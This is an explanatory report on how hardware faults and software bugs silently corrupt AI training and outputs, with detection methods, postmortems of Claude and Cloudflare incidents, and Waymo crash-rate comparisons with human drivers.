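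Corruption can be much harder to notice than this. Salpekar and colleagues traced one incident to 32 neighbouring numbers, out of two trillion in the model, that had jumped by more than ten million. The size of the immediate disturbance also doesn't reliably predict the lasting damage. Xia and colleagues corrupted different parts of two small language models during training. Among errors in the models' forward calculations, those in the *queries* and *keys* did the most persistent damage. Queries and keys are the numbers that determine which earlier words a model uses when it processes the next one. Errors in them barely moved the loss at first, but changed what the model learned from then on. Errors in several other parts caused larger jumps in the loss, which faded as training continued.

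### A corrupted value in use

A hardware error that occurs while people are using a finished model usually leaves the model intact but can make an answer wrong. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) describes how a single bit flip can spread through a language model's calculations and change its output. Suppose a model answering a question about a medicine gives the fragment "10" a score of 0.90 and "100" a score of 0.05. If a corrupted value causes "100" to score higher than "10", the software writes "100". The model continues from that number, so the rest of the answer may fluently explain how to take 100 milligrams.

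A wrong answer caused by faulty hardware looks to the user like any other hallucination. If the developer repeats the question on a working chip, the answer will probably be right, but this doesn't prove that the first chip was at fault, because most chatbots choose among likely fragments of text at random and so their answers vary anyway. Nobody knows how many of the mistakes people attribute to models come from hardware, but the share is probably small. If one chip in 1,000 is defective and each answer uses eight chips, about 0.8 percent of answers involve a defective chip, and most of those will still be right because defective chips usually calculate correctly.

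The errors are spread unevenly, however. A permanent fault can affect one user after another until somebody removes the chip, and Meta warns that at its scale such errors can reach thousands of people. A fault can also cause a system to bypass privacy rules, because it can affect the calculations that enforce them as easily as any others.

### What error-correcting memory protects

Data centres protect stored numbers with *error-correcting codes* (ECC), which add extra bits to the data. For example, a small code can have four data bits, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and three check bits. Each check bit records whether a particular group of data bits contains an odd number of 1s. The groups are *abd*, *acd* and *bcd*. If *a* flips, the first two checks fail, and if *b* flips, the first and third fail. When only one bit flips, even if it is a check bit, the pattern of failed checks is different for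 each bit, so the memory can identify the wrong bit and flip it back.

The most common error-correcting codes correct one wrong bit and detect two, as Altenbernd and colleagues explain, but three or more can go undetected. The codes also don't catch errors that occur during a calculation. Suppose an arithmetic unit multiplies 2 by 3 and gets 7. The memory calculates check bits for 7 and stores them with it. Whenever the program reads the number, the check bits match because the 7 hasn't changed since it was stored.

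The evidence from ByteDance fits this explanation. Zheng and colleagues found no relationship between the number of errors that ECC reported on a GPU and silent corruption. Clock speeds and temperatures also looked normal. But memory can also cause silent corruption. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPU at the same company that saved an intermediate result and later read it back with one bit changed. ECC should have corrected this flip but did not react to it.

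### How often it happens

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training a language model. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions. Tyagi and colleagues attribute six of the 419 (1.4 percent) to silent data corruption, which is one every nine days. Google estimated a similar frequency for training its Gemini models, one every week or two.

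In a more recent Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues attribute 37 interruptions, or 5.5 percent, to silent corruption and other numerical faults. They traced all 37 to seven servers, and finding the cause took several hours to several days each time. The share is about four times as high as for Llama 3, but this doesn't necessarily mean that chips became less reliable. A few bad servers that stay in a job can cause many interruptions, and the engineers had also reduced other kinds of failure.

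Counts of interruptions miss corruption that doesn't interrupt training. To find it, Lei and colleagues built a system that checks calculations during training, and used it for 35 million GPU-hours. It detected 18 incidents on 13 defective GPUs, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Only three of the incidents had caused a visible failure. Llama 3's six interruptions, in roughly 21 million GPU-hours, come to one per 3.5 million. The counts are small and the hardware may have differed, but a lower rate is expected when only interruptions are recorded.

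All 18 incidents recurred on the same GPUs. The system would also have detected one-off errors in the calculations it checked, so this is good evidence that defective chips cause much more silent corruption in data centres than radiation does. Restarting a defective GPU did not fix it. One passed every test after a restart, but the same fault returned a month later.

Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's data centres. Ten had failed offline tests that used real training work, and 13 had caused problems in actual training jobs. A quarter of the faults appeared before the GPUs entered service, another quarter in the first two months, 10 percent within six months, and 40 percent after about a year. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. Once a GPU began making errors, it usually made more over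 time.

The defects differed greatly. In tests of matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI models, one GPU got every 64-bit result wrong and took 50 times as long as normal, while another was wrong less than 1 percent of the time. Some GPUs failed only for numbers in a certain range. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the work that had first suggested a defect, the proportion of wrong results ranged from 100 percent to one in 100 million.

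This explains why standard tests perform poorly. They run fixed calculations for a fixed time and may never use the numbers that trigger the fault. Zheng and colleagues compared three offline tools, which found 20, 30 and 37.5 percent of the defective GPUs, so even the best missed over 60 percent. In the study by Lei and colleagues, the manufacturer's tests found two of eight faulty machines. They point out that all eight had already passed strict screening, which had removed the GPUs with obvious defects. A test can therefore catch most bad chips in a new delivery and still miss most of those that later corrupt a training job. The two ByteDance studies share several authors and may include some of the same GPUs, so they do not fully confirm each other.

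### Injecting faults on purpose

Real defects are rare and hard to control, so researchers also simulate them. In *fault injection*, a program changes numbers during a calculation, and the researchers compare the result with that of an otherwise identical run.

Tyagi and colleagues, most of whom work at the chipmaker NVIDIA, simulated the circuits of the company's H100 GPU. They fixed individual points in the circuits at 0 or 1 and collected more than 6,000 patterns of wrong results. They then inserted patterns that the chip's own error detection had missed into 7,664 complete training runs of two small language models, with 124 million and 355 million adjustable numbers. Each run used 16 GPUs, one of which was treated as defective. The probability of an error at each training step ranged from 0.1 percent to 100 percent.

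Depending on the model and number format, between 57 and 76 percent of the runs produced a model whose quality was within 1 percent of normal. The table gives the results for the smaller model. FP16 is a 16-bit format with fewer exponent bits than bfloat16, and FP8 is an 8-bit format.

| Format | Quality unchanged | Quality changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
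| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

FP8 had by far the most crashes, but almost all the runs that finished were normal, so Tyagi and colleagues rank it as the most resilient format. FP8 is better described as turning silent damage into visible failures, which is useful if operators can easily restart the runs.

Errors in up to 1 percent of training steps did not measurably affect the models' final quality, but errors in 5 percent or more did. Errors that began early in training did more harm. In some runs the loss looked normal throughout while the model's internal numbers moved steadily away from those of the fault-free model. Such models scored somewhat worse on two language tests, so a normal loss curve does not prove that a model is undamaged.

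Altenbernd and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin trained models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters on a real GPU while flipping bits in the inputs to its matrix multiplications. When they flipped each bit position in turn, only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect. More frequent faults did more damage. After 1,000 steps, the smallest model's loss was 4.30 without faults, and it was the same with faults in one step in 1,000. It rose to 4.33 with faults in one step in 100, 4.77 with faults in one in ten, and 7.38 with faults in every step. In longer runs, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps on average.

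The two studies differ on where faults do the most harm. The Berlin team found that errors in the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, had little lasting effect, while those in the backward pass, which calculates the gradient, did far more harm. In the NVIDIA experiments, errors in the forward pass were among the most damaging, and errors in the final gradients did little because averaging over 16 GPUs diluted them. The Berlin team used a single GPU, so its experiments had no such averaging. It also flipped single bits, while the NVIDIA team corrupted blocks of numbers.

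Injection can therefore show that a particular error causes a particular kind of damage, and whether a safeguard works against it, but not how often such errors occur. Altenbernd and colleagues describe their fault rates as stress tests, well above those in real data centres. The results also depend on whether the injected errors resemble real ones. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a detailed model of a data-centre GPU for more than three million simulator-hours. Of 600 million corrupted values, about half had become zero. Excluding zeros, infinities and NaNs, fewer than 40 percent of the wrong values had a single flipped bit, and exponent bits flipped least often. An experiment that flips one exponent bit at a time is therefore studying a harmful but unusual error.

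Programs that check for infinity and NaN probably catch more hardware faults than Tung and colleagues suggest. They infer that such programs may catch few faults, because infinity and NaN made up only 1 percent of the corrupted values in their study. But the average fault corrupted about 24,000 values, and a single NaN among them would be enough to reveal the fault.

Circuit simulations also have limits. Tung and colleagues considered only points stuck at 0 or 1, whereas many ageing faults are delays that depend on heat and voltage. Real defects can also change when they are observed. When Zheng and colleagues added detailed monitoring to two defective GPUs, the GPUs' error rates fell, presumably because the monitoring altered the timing. Nobody has repeated these experiments thousands of times on a model with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, because each run would cost too much.

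### Finding the defective chip

ByteDance's SDCHunter finds defective GPUs by repeating the work that went wrong. After a suspicious event, it splits the GPUs in half, gives both halves the same data and compares short summaries of their results. Healthy GPUs should produce results that are identical to the last bit, but engineers first have to fix the order of every addition, because rounding makes the total depend on the order. Zheng and colleagues report that this hardly slowed training and cut debugging time by 70 percent. The replay takes fewer than 100 training steps. The job can resume within an hour without the suspect group, and engineers then need less than another hour to identify the defective GPU.

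The method has helped resolve 40 incidents at ByteDance. Zheng and colleagues say it found all the confirmed defective GPUs, but that count would leave out any defective GPU that no method had detected. It detected 91 percent of artificial faults, which is a fairer test. Its main weakness is that it starts only after something looks wrong, and most of the incidents that Lei and colleagues found had produced no visible failure.

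A more thorough approach is to do every calculation twice, on different hardware, and compare the results. Tung and colleagues estimate that detecting an error this way takes twice the computing, and correcting it takes three times, because a third result is needed to form a majority. This is rarely acceptable for a training job that costs millions of dollars.

Lei and colleagues avoid most of this extra work in two ways. Training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later, so the system compares the two versions. It also checks matrix multiplication with a checksum. Suppose a GPU multiplies the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct result has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), whose sums are 41 and 93. A shortcut gives the same sums without the full multiplication. Adding up the rows of the second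 matrix gives 11 and 15, and multiplying the first matrix by these two numbers gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If the GPU had calculated 51 instead of 50, its second row would add up to 94 instead of 93, and the check would fail. For large matrices, the shortcut takes a tiny fraction of the work of the full multiplication.

Rounding complicates this check because the two sums often differ slightly in a 16-bit format, even on a healthy GPU. Lei and colleagues therefore calculate the checksums from 32-bit intermediate results, which revealed errors about 10,000 times smaller than 16-bit results could. When a check fails, the system repeats the calculation while the GPU would otherwise be idle. Other tests found one defective GPU that the system had missed because the errors occurred in a part of the program it did not cover.

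Altenbernd and colleagues check the updates instead of the calculations. If the size of an update suddenly jumps, their program repeats the step. In runs of 10,000 steps, injected faults raised the loss of the largest model from 3.26 to 3.34, and repeating the suspicious steps brought it back to 3.26. But the researchers switched the faults off during the repetition, whereas a GPU with a permanent defect might make the same mistake again.

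Xia and colleagues recalculate only the queries and keys, watch other parts for unusual values, and scale the gradient so that bit flips in it do less harm. The program multiplies the whole gradient by 2¹⁵, then divides it by the same number before the update. For example, a gradient of 2⁻²⁰ has the exponent code 107, or 01101011 in binary. Flipping the fourth bit from the left would multiply the gradient by 65,536. After scaling, the code is 122, or 01111010, and the same flip divides the gradient by 65,536. The gradient then contributes almost nothing to the update, which is much less harmful than contributing far too much.

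| Method | Reported by | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| Do everything twice | Tung and colleagues | about 100% |
| Replay after an alarm | Zheng and colleagues | under 4% while it runs |
| Checksums and reused calculations | Lei and colleagues | 0.86% |
| Check the size of updates | Altenbernd and colleagues | about 1% |
| Recalculate selected parts | Xia and colleagues | 1.65% to 6.76% |

These overhead figures come from different models and machines. When Xia and colleagues tried the Berlin team's method in their own set-up, the overhead was 11 to 12 percent instead of 1 percent. The 0.86 percent figure also depends on checking only a sample of the matrix multiplications.

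Companies also test chips they have no reason to suspect. Meta tests its whole fleet during maintenance every 45 to 60 days. It also runs very short tests alongside normal work, which cover the fleet within days. Such tests matter most for chips used to answer users' questions, because there is no loss curve to reveal a problem.

### Corrupted data in an airliner

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from the pilots. More than a dozen people were hurt, and the crew diverted to Tampa. On November 28, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the A320's flight controls. It asked airlines to modify about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of all A320-family planes in service, before their next normal flight. Most needed an earlier version of the software reinstalled in a flight-control computer,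 which took a few hours. By December 1, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the modification.

The fault in the aircraft's computer is the same kind as a bit flip in a GPU, although the computer does not use AI. Radiation is a greater concern in aircraft because it is hundreds of times stronger at cruising altitude than at sea level. A transient flip leaves no physical damage, so it is hard to prove that radiation caused a particular incident. Airbus acted anyway after a single known event, whereas Meta kept training Llama 3 despite unexpected interruptions every three hours. The different responses are justified because a corrupted training job wastes computing time and engineers can go back to a checkpoint, but an aircraft that pitches down near the ground may crash before the pilots can correct it.

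The remedy also shows that software can affect how much harm a hardware fault does. Most of the aircraft kept the same computers, so the earlier software version apparently handled corrupted data better.

In a self-driving car, the danger of a hardware fault depends on how long it lasts. If a transient bit flip makes the car miss a pedestrian in one camera image, the next image arrives a fraction of a second later and the car can still brake. A permanent defect that corrupts the same calculation in every image may prevent the car from detecting the pedestrian at all.

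## How do software faults spoil the output of a sound model?

Even on healthy chips, a well-trained model can give bad answers if the software that runs it has a bug. A question to a chatbot passes through several programs besides the model:

- A *router* sends the question to one of many servers, which may have different settings.
- The server groups questions from several users into a *batch* and processes them together, which is cheaper than answering one at a time.
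- The chips run the model as machine code. A *compiler* produced this code from the developers' program, rearranging the calculations to make them faster.
- Numerical routines multiply matrices, add up long lists of numbers and sort the results.
- A *sampler* turns the model's scores into probabilities and picks the next *token*, a word or fragment of text.

A setting called *temperature* controls how randomly the sampler picks tokens. At temperature zero, the sampler should always pick the most probable token. At higher temperatures, it picks at random, usually after discarding the least likely tokens.

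### Three bugs in Claude

In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three bugs that overlapped in time, none of them in the models.

The first fault was in the router. From August 5, it sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming version that could read up to a million tokens at once. At first, this affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed work sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16 percent were misrouted.

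The fault affected a much larger share of users than of requests. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even at a constant misrouting rate of 0.8 percent, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30 percent chance of at least one being misrouted. The requests were not independent, however, because the router tended to send follow-up messages to the same server, so some users got a series of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

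Routing errors can also give users a different model from the one they chose. In *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a ChatGPT user reported that a request for GPT-5.6 had gone to the smaller GPT-5.5-mini, with no notice on the screen.

Anthropic's second bug came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. From August 25, a feature meant to speed up the servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An answer to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic undid the change on September 2 and added a test for unexpected characters. That test would not catch errors made of ordinary characters, such as a wrong digit in a dose.

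### How two precisions can disagree

The third bug began with a problem Anthropic had noticed in December 2024. At temperature zero, its sampler on TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable token, the one it was supposed to pick.

The cause was a mismatch in rounding. Claude's probabilities are in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, but the TPU processor that handles them is built for 32-bit numbers. The compiler may therefore convert some operations to 32 bits to save time and leave others at 16.

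Suppose a model's two most likely next words are "left" and "right". Between 0.25 and 0.5, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 1/512, so both probabilities round to 205/512:

| Next word | 32 bits | 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| left | 0.4010 | 0.4004 |
| right | 0.4005 | 0.4004 |

A routine that works in 32 bits ranks "left" first. A routine that works in 16 bits finds a tie, and if it breaks ties by order in the vocabulary, it may rank "right" first. Both routines work as intended, but using the result of one in the other can cause an error. If the first routine reports a maximum of 0.4010, and the second discards every word whose 16-bit probability is below that maximum, it will discard "left", the word that set the maximum. Anthropic's sampler is more complicated because it coordinates many chips, but the mismatch had the same effect.

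In December, the engineers added a workaround for temperature zero. On August 26, 2025, they released a rewritten sampler that fixed the mismatch, and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug. The sampler used *approximate top-k*, a fast routine that finds the most probable tokens but may miss a few of the less probable ones, which the sampler rarely picks anyway. A compiler bug made this routine return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and without the workaround the most probable token could disappear again.

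The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after the routine and whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 and restored the old code for that model on September 4. It did the same for Opus 3 on September 12, after users reported matching symptoms. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but restored the old code for that model too. The engineers then found that an exact top-k routine was no longer much slower than the approximate one, so they switched to it and moved more of the calculations to 32 bits.

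Compilers often cause such errors. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 116 confirmed bugs in the compiler of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models. All of them produced wrong results without a crash or a warning, and one prevented a language model called OLMo from training properly. In the same study, five existing compiler-testing tools together found only 33.8 percent of the bugs in a benchmark of this kind.

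### Why Anthropic's tests missed the bugs

Before a release, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety tests, checks some answers by hand and tries the change on a small group of users. These checks did not show the decline that users were reporting. One reason, according to the company, is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a corrupted token may not change the final score.

Benchmarks are also too noisy to reveal rare faults. Suppose a model normally answers 80 percent of 500 questions correctly. Chance alone moves the result by about 1.8 percentage points from one set of questions to another. A bug that ruined 0.8 percent of the answers would lower the score by only about 0.6 points. If it ruined 16 percent, the score would fall by almost 13 points. That drop would be obvious if the test questions went through the faulty router, but a benchmark run on a separate test server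 bypasses the router.

A trial on a small group of users has a similar weakness. The routing bug did little damage for 24 days, until a change elsewhere made it much worse. Anthropic did not at first connect that change, which looked routine, with the surge in complaints on August 29. The company sells Claude through its own service and through Amazon's and Google's, and the symptoms differed among the three. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

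Anthropic's diagnosis was still changing in September. On September 9, *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on the company's status page, described two bugs as resolved. Three days later the company said that one of them had also affected Opus 3, and the postmortem of September 17 described three bugs.

Anthropic developed tests that better distinguish a working version from a broken one. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers and to build better tools for investigating users' reports. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), found this response odd. He pointed to an apparent lack of *unit tests*, small automatic checks of single pieces of code, and complained that the company was relying even more on evaluations of the whole model.

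It is easy to check, without a benchmark, whether a top-k routine returns the largest number in a list. But a unit test runs code in isolation, and this bug depended on the batch size and the neighbouring operations, so a test with the wrong batch size would have passed.

### Faults around the model in 2026

Anthropic received another series of complaints in the spring of 2026, this time with unit tests in place. According to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the problems came from the product built around the models, not from the models or the servers that ran them. That product controls what the model reads and how long it can reason.

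On March 26, engineers released a change meant to save users money when they returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but it did so at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had taken earlier steps, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole program and use by Anthropic's own staff. The fault occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change suppressed it in most of the sessions where engineers might have seen it. They took more than a week to find the cause.

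On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model, limiting final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but one test in a broader set run later showed a 3 percent drop, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20. The company had also caused complaints by deliberately lowering the default amount of reasoning in March to make the tool faster, a change it reversed in April.

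Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had by then cancelled their subscriptions, and quoted an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

According to the postmortem, Anthropic had two of its models review the faulty code, along with the related code they needed to understand it. Opus 4.6 missed the bug, but the newer Opus 4.7 found it.

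### Different answers at temperature zero

At temperature zero, a model should always give the same answer to the same question, but in practice it often doesn't. Rounding makes a total depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, refutes many engineers' assumption that this order varies mainly because the thousands of small processors in a GPU finish at unpredictable times. When its program multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical down to the last bit.

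The size of the batch varies. When a server has many requests, each processor can add up a whole list of numbers. When it has few, some processors would be idle, so the software splits each list among several of them and combines their subtotals. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. A single processor adding them in order gets 1234, which it rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If another processor adds the two 4s first, the total is 1238, which rounds to 1240. The number of other people using the service at that moment can therefore affect the answer.

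These differences are usually too small to matter, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Thinking Machines, an AI company, asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The other differences appeared later.

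When the researchers replaced the numerical routines with versions that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were the same. The new routines were slower, although the researchers had made little effort to optimise them. In a test with a smaller model, a batch of 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Both versions of the birthplace are right, because Queens is part of New York City, and variation isn't an error in itself. A fixed order of addition doesn't make a model more accurate either, since the model can give the same wrong answer every time. A fixed order mainly helps engineers reproduce faults. Anthropic's top-k bug appeared only at certain batch sizes, so a prompt that failed for a customer could work when somebody tried it again.

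Small numerical differences can also damage training. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces answers, and a training program adjusts the model according to how good the answers are. The software that produces the answers often rounds differently from the software that makes the adjustments. In one experiment by Thinking Machines, this mismatch made training collapse partway through. Training ran smoothly when the two programs matched exactly, and also when the researchers kept the mismatch but applied a standard statistical correction.

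### Bugs in training code

A bug in the training software can leave a model permanently worse without triggering an alarm. In 2022, the company Hugging Face was training BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion adjustable numbers, on 384 GPUs. The software split most of the model among the GPUs but gave each a full copy of certain small parts. These copies should have stayed identical, but a bug made the software apply gradient clipping, which shrinks oversized corrections, only to those on the first GPU, and the copies slowly diverged. The loss and accuracy looked normal. The developers noticed after ten days, while investigating a different problem, and spent nine more days repairing the damage.

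Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, collected 88 silent errors from bug reports, forums and industry accounts. Users' code and the training framework each caused 32 percent of the errors, while hardware, including its drivers, caused only 12 percent. Most of the errors produced models that were wrong or worse than they should have been.

The researchers then built TrainCheck, a tool that infers rules from good training programs and checks at every step that training follows them. One rule might be that copies of the same number on different GPUs must stay equal. BLOOM's training broke this rule. They recreated 20 real errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 within one training step. Existing methods caught two, according to the University of Michigan (2025), where the researchers work.

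TrainCheck would probably do less well on errors in general, because the researchers selected well-documented errors with known causes and could not include any that nobody has noticed. The timing of a check also matters. *torchtest2* (2026), a tool that examines a model before training starts, cannot detect 15 of the 18 errors that the TrainCheck team published, because those 15 arise in the code around the model.

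In *Plumbline*, Wen, Wang and colleagues at Amazon (2026) looked for new errors instead of recreating old ones. They tested three training frameworks on five recent models by comparing each stage with a trusted reference, such as files released by the model's developer. In September and October 2026 they found 61 problems, of which 32 were silent. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed a whole-run check of whether training followed its recipe and remained stable. Nobody knows how many problems the engineers missed, so these numbers don't give a detection rate, but they do show that a falling loss is weak evidence that a run is free of errors.

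In one case, the software loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with the rows and columns of some of its matrices swapped. The matrices were square, so their dimensions still matched and nothing crashed. The loss began at 17.08 instead of 1.48, then fell as training repaired some of the damage. With another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the software left out the token that marks the end of a reply, so the model got no training in when to stop.

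Rounding can also cancel training updates without anyone noticing. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so if a training step would change a weight of 0.02 by 0.000005, the result rounds back to the old value. The same thing happens at the next step. In a run with updates of about this size, Wen and colleagues found that 92 percent of the sampled weights that should have changed stayed exactly the same, although the loss looked normal.

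### The Cloudflare outage

A software fault near a model can also stop services that have little to do with AI. Cloudflare relays traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. One of its filters is a model that estimates whether a visitor is a person or a bot (an automated program). The model uses a list of *features*, the traits of a request that help tell the two apart. Cloudflare's servers receive a new copy of this list every few minutes so they can respond to new kinds of bot.

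On November 18, 2025, engineers changed who could see certain tables in a database. The change was correct, but the program that compiled the model's list of features was written to work with only one set of tables visible. When a second set became visible, the program listed features more than once. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software on the servers had room for 200. The new list exceeded that limit, and the server software crashed instead of rejecting the file.

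According to Cloudflare (2025), this was its worst outage since 2019. Visitors to its customers' websites got error pages. The fault also disabled the company's login check, so many customers could not sign in to change their settings. It disabled a data store that other Cloudflare products relied on as well. The software for diagnosing errors used so much computing power that it slowed the remaining traffic.

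The cause was hard to recognise. At first only part of the database had received the change, so every five minutes the servers might get either a good list or a bad one. The network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's computers, happened to go down at the same time, and engineers suspected an attack. About three hours after the first errors, they stopped sending out the bad list and replaced it with an old one. Traffic was largely back to normal by 14:30 UTC, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

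For customers still on an older version of Cloudflare's software, the fault gave every visitor a bot score of zero but produced no error pages. Websites that used the score to block bots turned away real people, and the fault was harder to spot there than a crash. Customers who didn't use the score were unaffected, so they were clearly better off on the older version. Cloudflare has since begun to check its own configuration files as strictly as those from customers, and to add switches that can turn off a feature across the whole network.

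Undoing a bad change is usually the quickest remedy, but the undoing also depends on software. In a 2026 outage that OpenAI described, a routing update was incompatible with the version of an internal service then in use, and requests failed across ChatGPT, the company's programming tool Codex and its developer service. Engineers restored service by undoing the update, but a separate bug in the system that distributes such updates then led to a second disruption.

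## Do AI systems make fewer errors than people doing the same work?

AI systems make different errors from the people they replace. Whether replacing people reduces harm depends on the work. Researchers have reached quite different answers for driving, medicine and office jobs, partly because they compared AI systems with people in different ways.

### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison of error rates requires that people and the AI system do the same tasks under the same conditions. Suppose nine-tenths of the scans a hospital gives to a program are easy, and nine-tenths of those it gives to its radiologists are difficult. The program is wrong on 2 percent of easy scans and 20 percent of difficult ones, while the radiologists are wrong on 1 percent and 10 percent. The program's overall error rate is then 3.8 percent and the radiologists' is 9.1 percent, even though the program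 is wrong twice as often on both kinds of scan.

A fair comparison also has to define an error the same way for AI systems and people. If a company must report every scratch on its driverless cars while ordinary drivers report only serious crashes, a simple count will make the cars look dangerous. The comparison has to cover severity as well as frequency, because errors differ widely in the harm they do.

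### Waymo's crash record

The best data are on driving. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the taxis had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only the kind of crash that people typically report to the police.

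Most of the work in comparing driverless cars with human drivers went into making their crash records comparable. Companies that run driverless cars have to report their crashes to NHTSA, and until a rule change in 2025 they had to report even trivial ones, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Ordinary drivers generally have to report only crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 in damage, and they leave about half of all crashes unreported.

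The IIHS researchers took the companies' reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed hundreds of duplicates. They also removed incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash took place. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. They counted any crash in which an airbag deployed, but not a crash in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22 percent met this standard. Waymo's cars had 89 of these crashes, 64 of them while driving without a human.

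In that period Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles without a driver and had 64 such crashes, or roughly 1.3 per million miles. The human rate in the same places was about four per million, based on 222 billion miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 200 crashes. Chance could easily move a count of 64 by 16 in either direction, so the reduction could be anywhere from 60 to 76 percent.

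The least certain step is judging which crashes a reasonable person would report. But even if the researchers had wrongly excluded half of Waymo's reportable crashes, the true count would be 128, still 36 percent below the human rate. Real drivers also fail to report many crashes that a reasonable person would, so the method may be somewhat biased against Waymo.

The result applies to Waymo, not to driverless cars in general. Of the other reportable crashes, 50 involved cars from Cruise, 10 from Zoox and 10 from other companies. These companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

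### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's own comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure is less certain because it is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. A count that small would also be consistent with a true reduction of 85 percent.

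Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police records for passenger vehicles in each city, excluding freeways, and then makes two adjustments. It gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most, since a taxi spends more time downtown than the average car. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32 percent of them are never reported to the police. Without this second adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent, instead of 82.

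Waymo sells rides and wants to expand, so it has an interest in a favourable result. However, it uses crash reports that NHTSA publishes, and it lists the ones it counted so that other researchers can repeat the calculation. IIHS found 81 percent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo did. This is good support for Waymo's result, but it isn't fully independent because IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

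The two disagree much more about individual cities:

| | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −76% | −71% |
| San Francisco | −35% | −90% |
| Los Angeles | −71% | −65% |
| Austin | +4% | −84% |
| All locations | −68% | −82% |

IIHS had few crashes to analyze in Austin, so its figure there means little. San Francisco is more puzzling. Among the three larger samples, it has the smallest reduction in one column and the largest in the other. The columns cover different crashes over different periods, and Waymo's weighting by district may also contribute to the difference. In Waymo's data, its cars have similar injury-crash rates in San Francisco and Phoenix, 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, while the estimated human rates are 6.71 and 1.95. The larger percentage reduction in San Francisco is therefore almost entirely due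 to the much higher estimate of how often people crash there.

### Different kinds of crash

Total crashes can fall even if one type of crash has not become rarer. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types, instead of the crash rate, for automated driving systems (ADS). This comparison doesn't require mileage data, so Jang could include every company that reports to NHTSA. Jang used a language model to classify 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024, based on the companies' descriptions, into the types used in a national sample of police-reported crashes.

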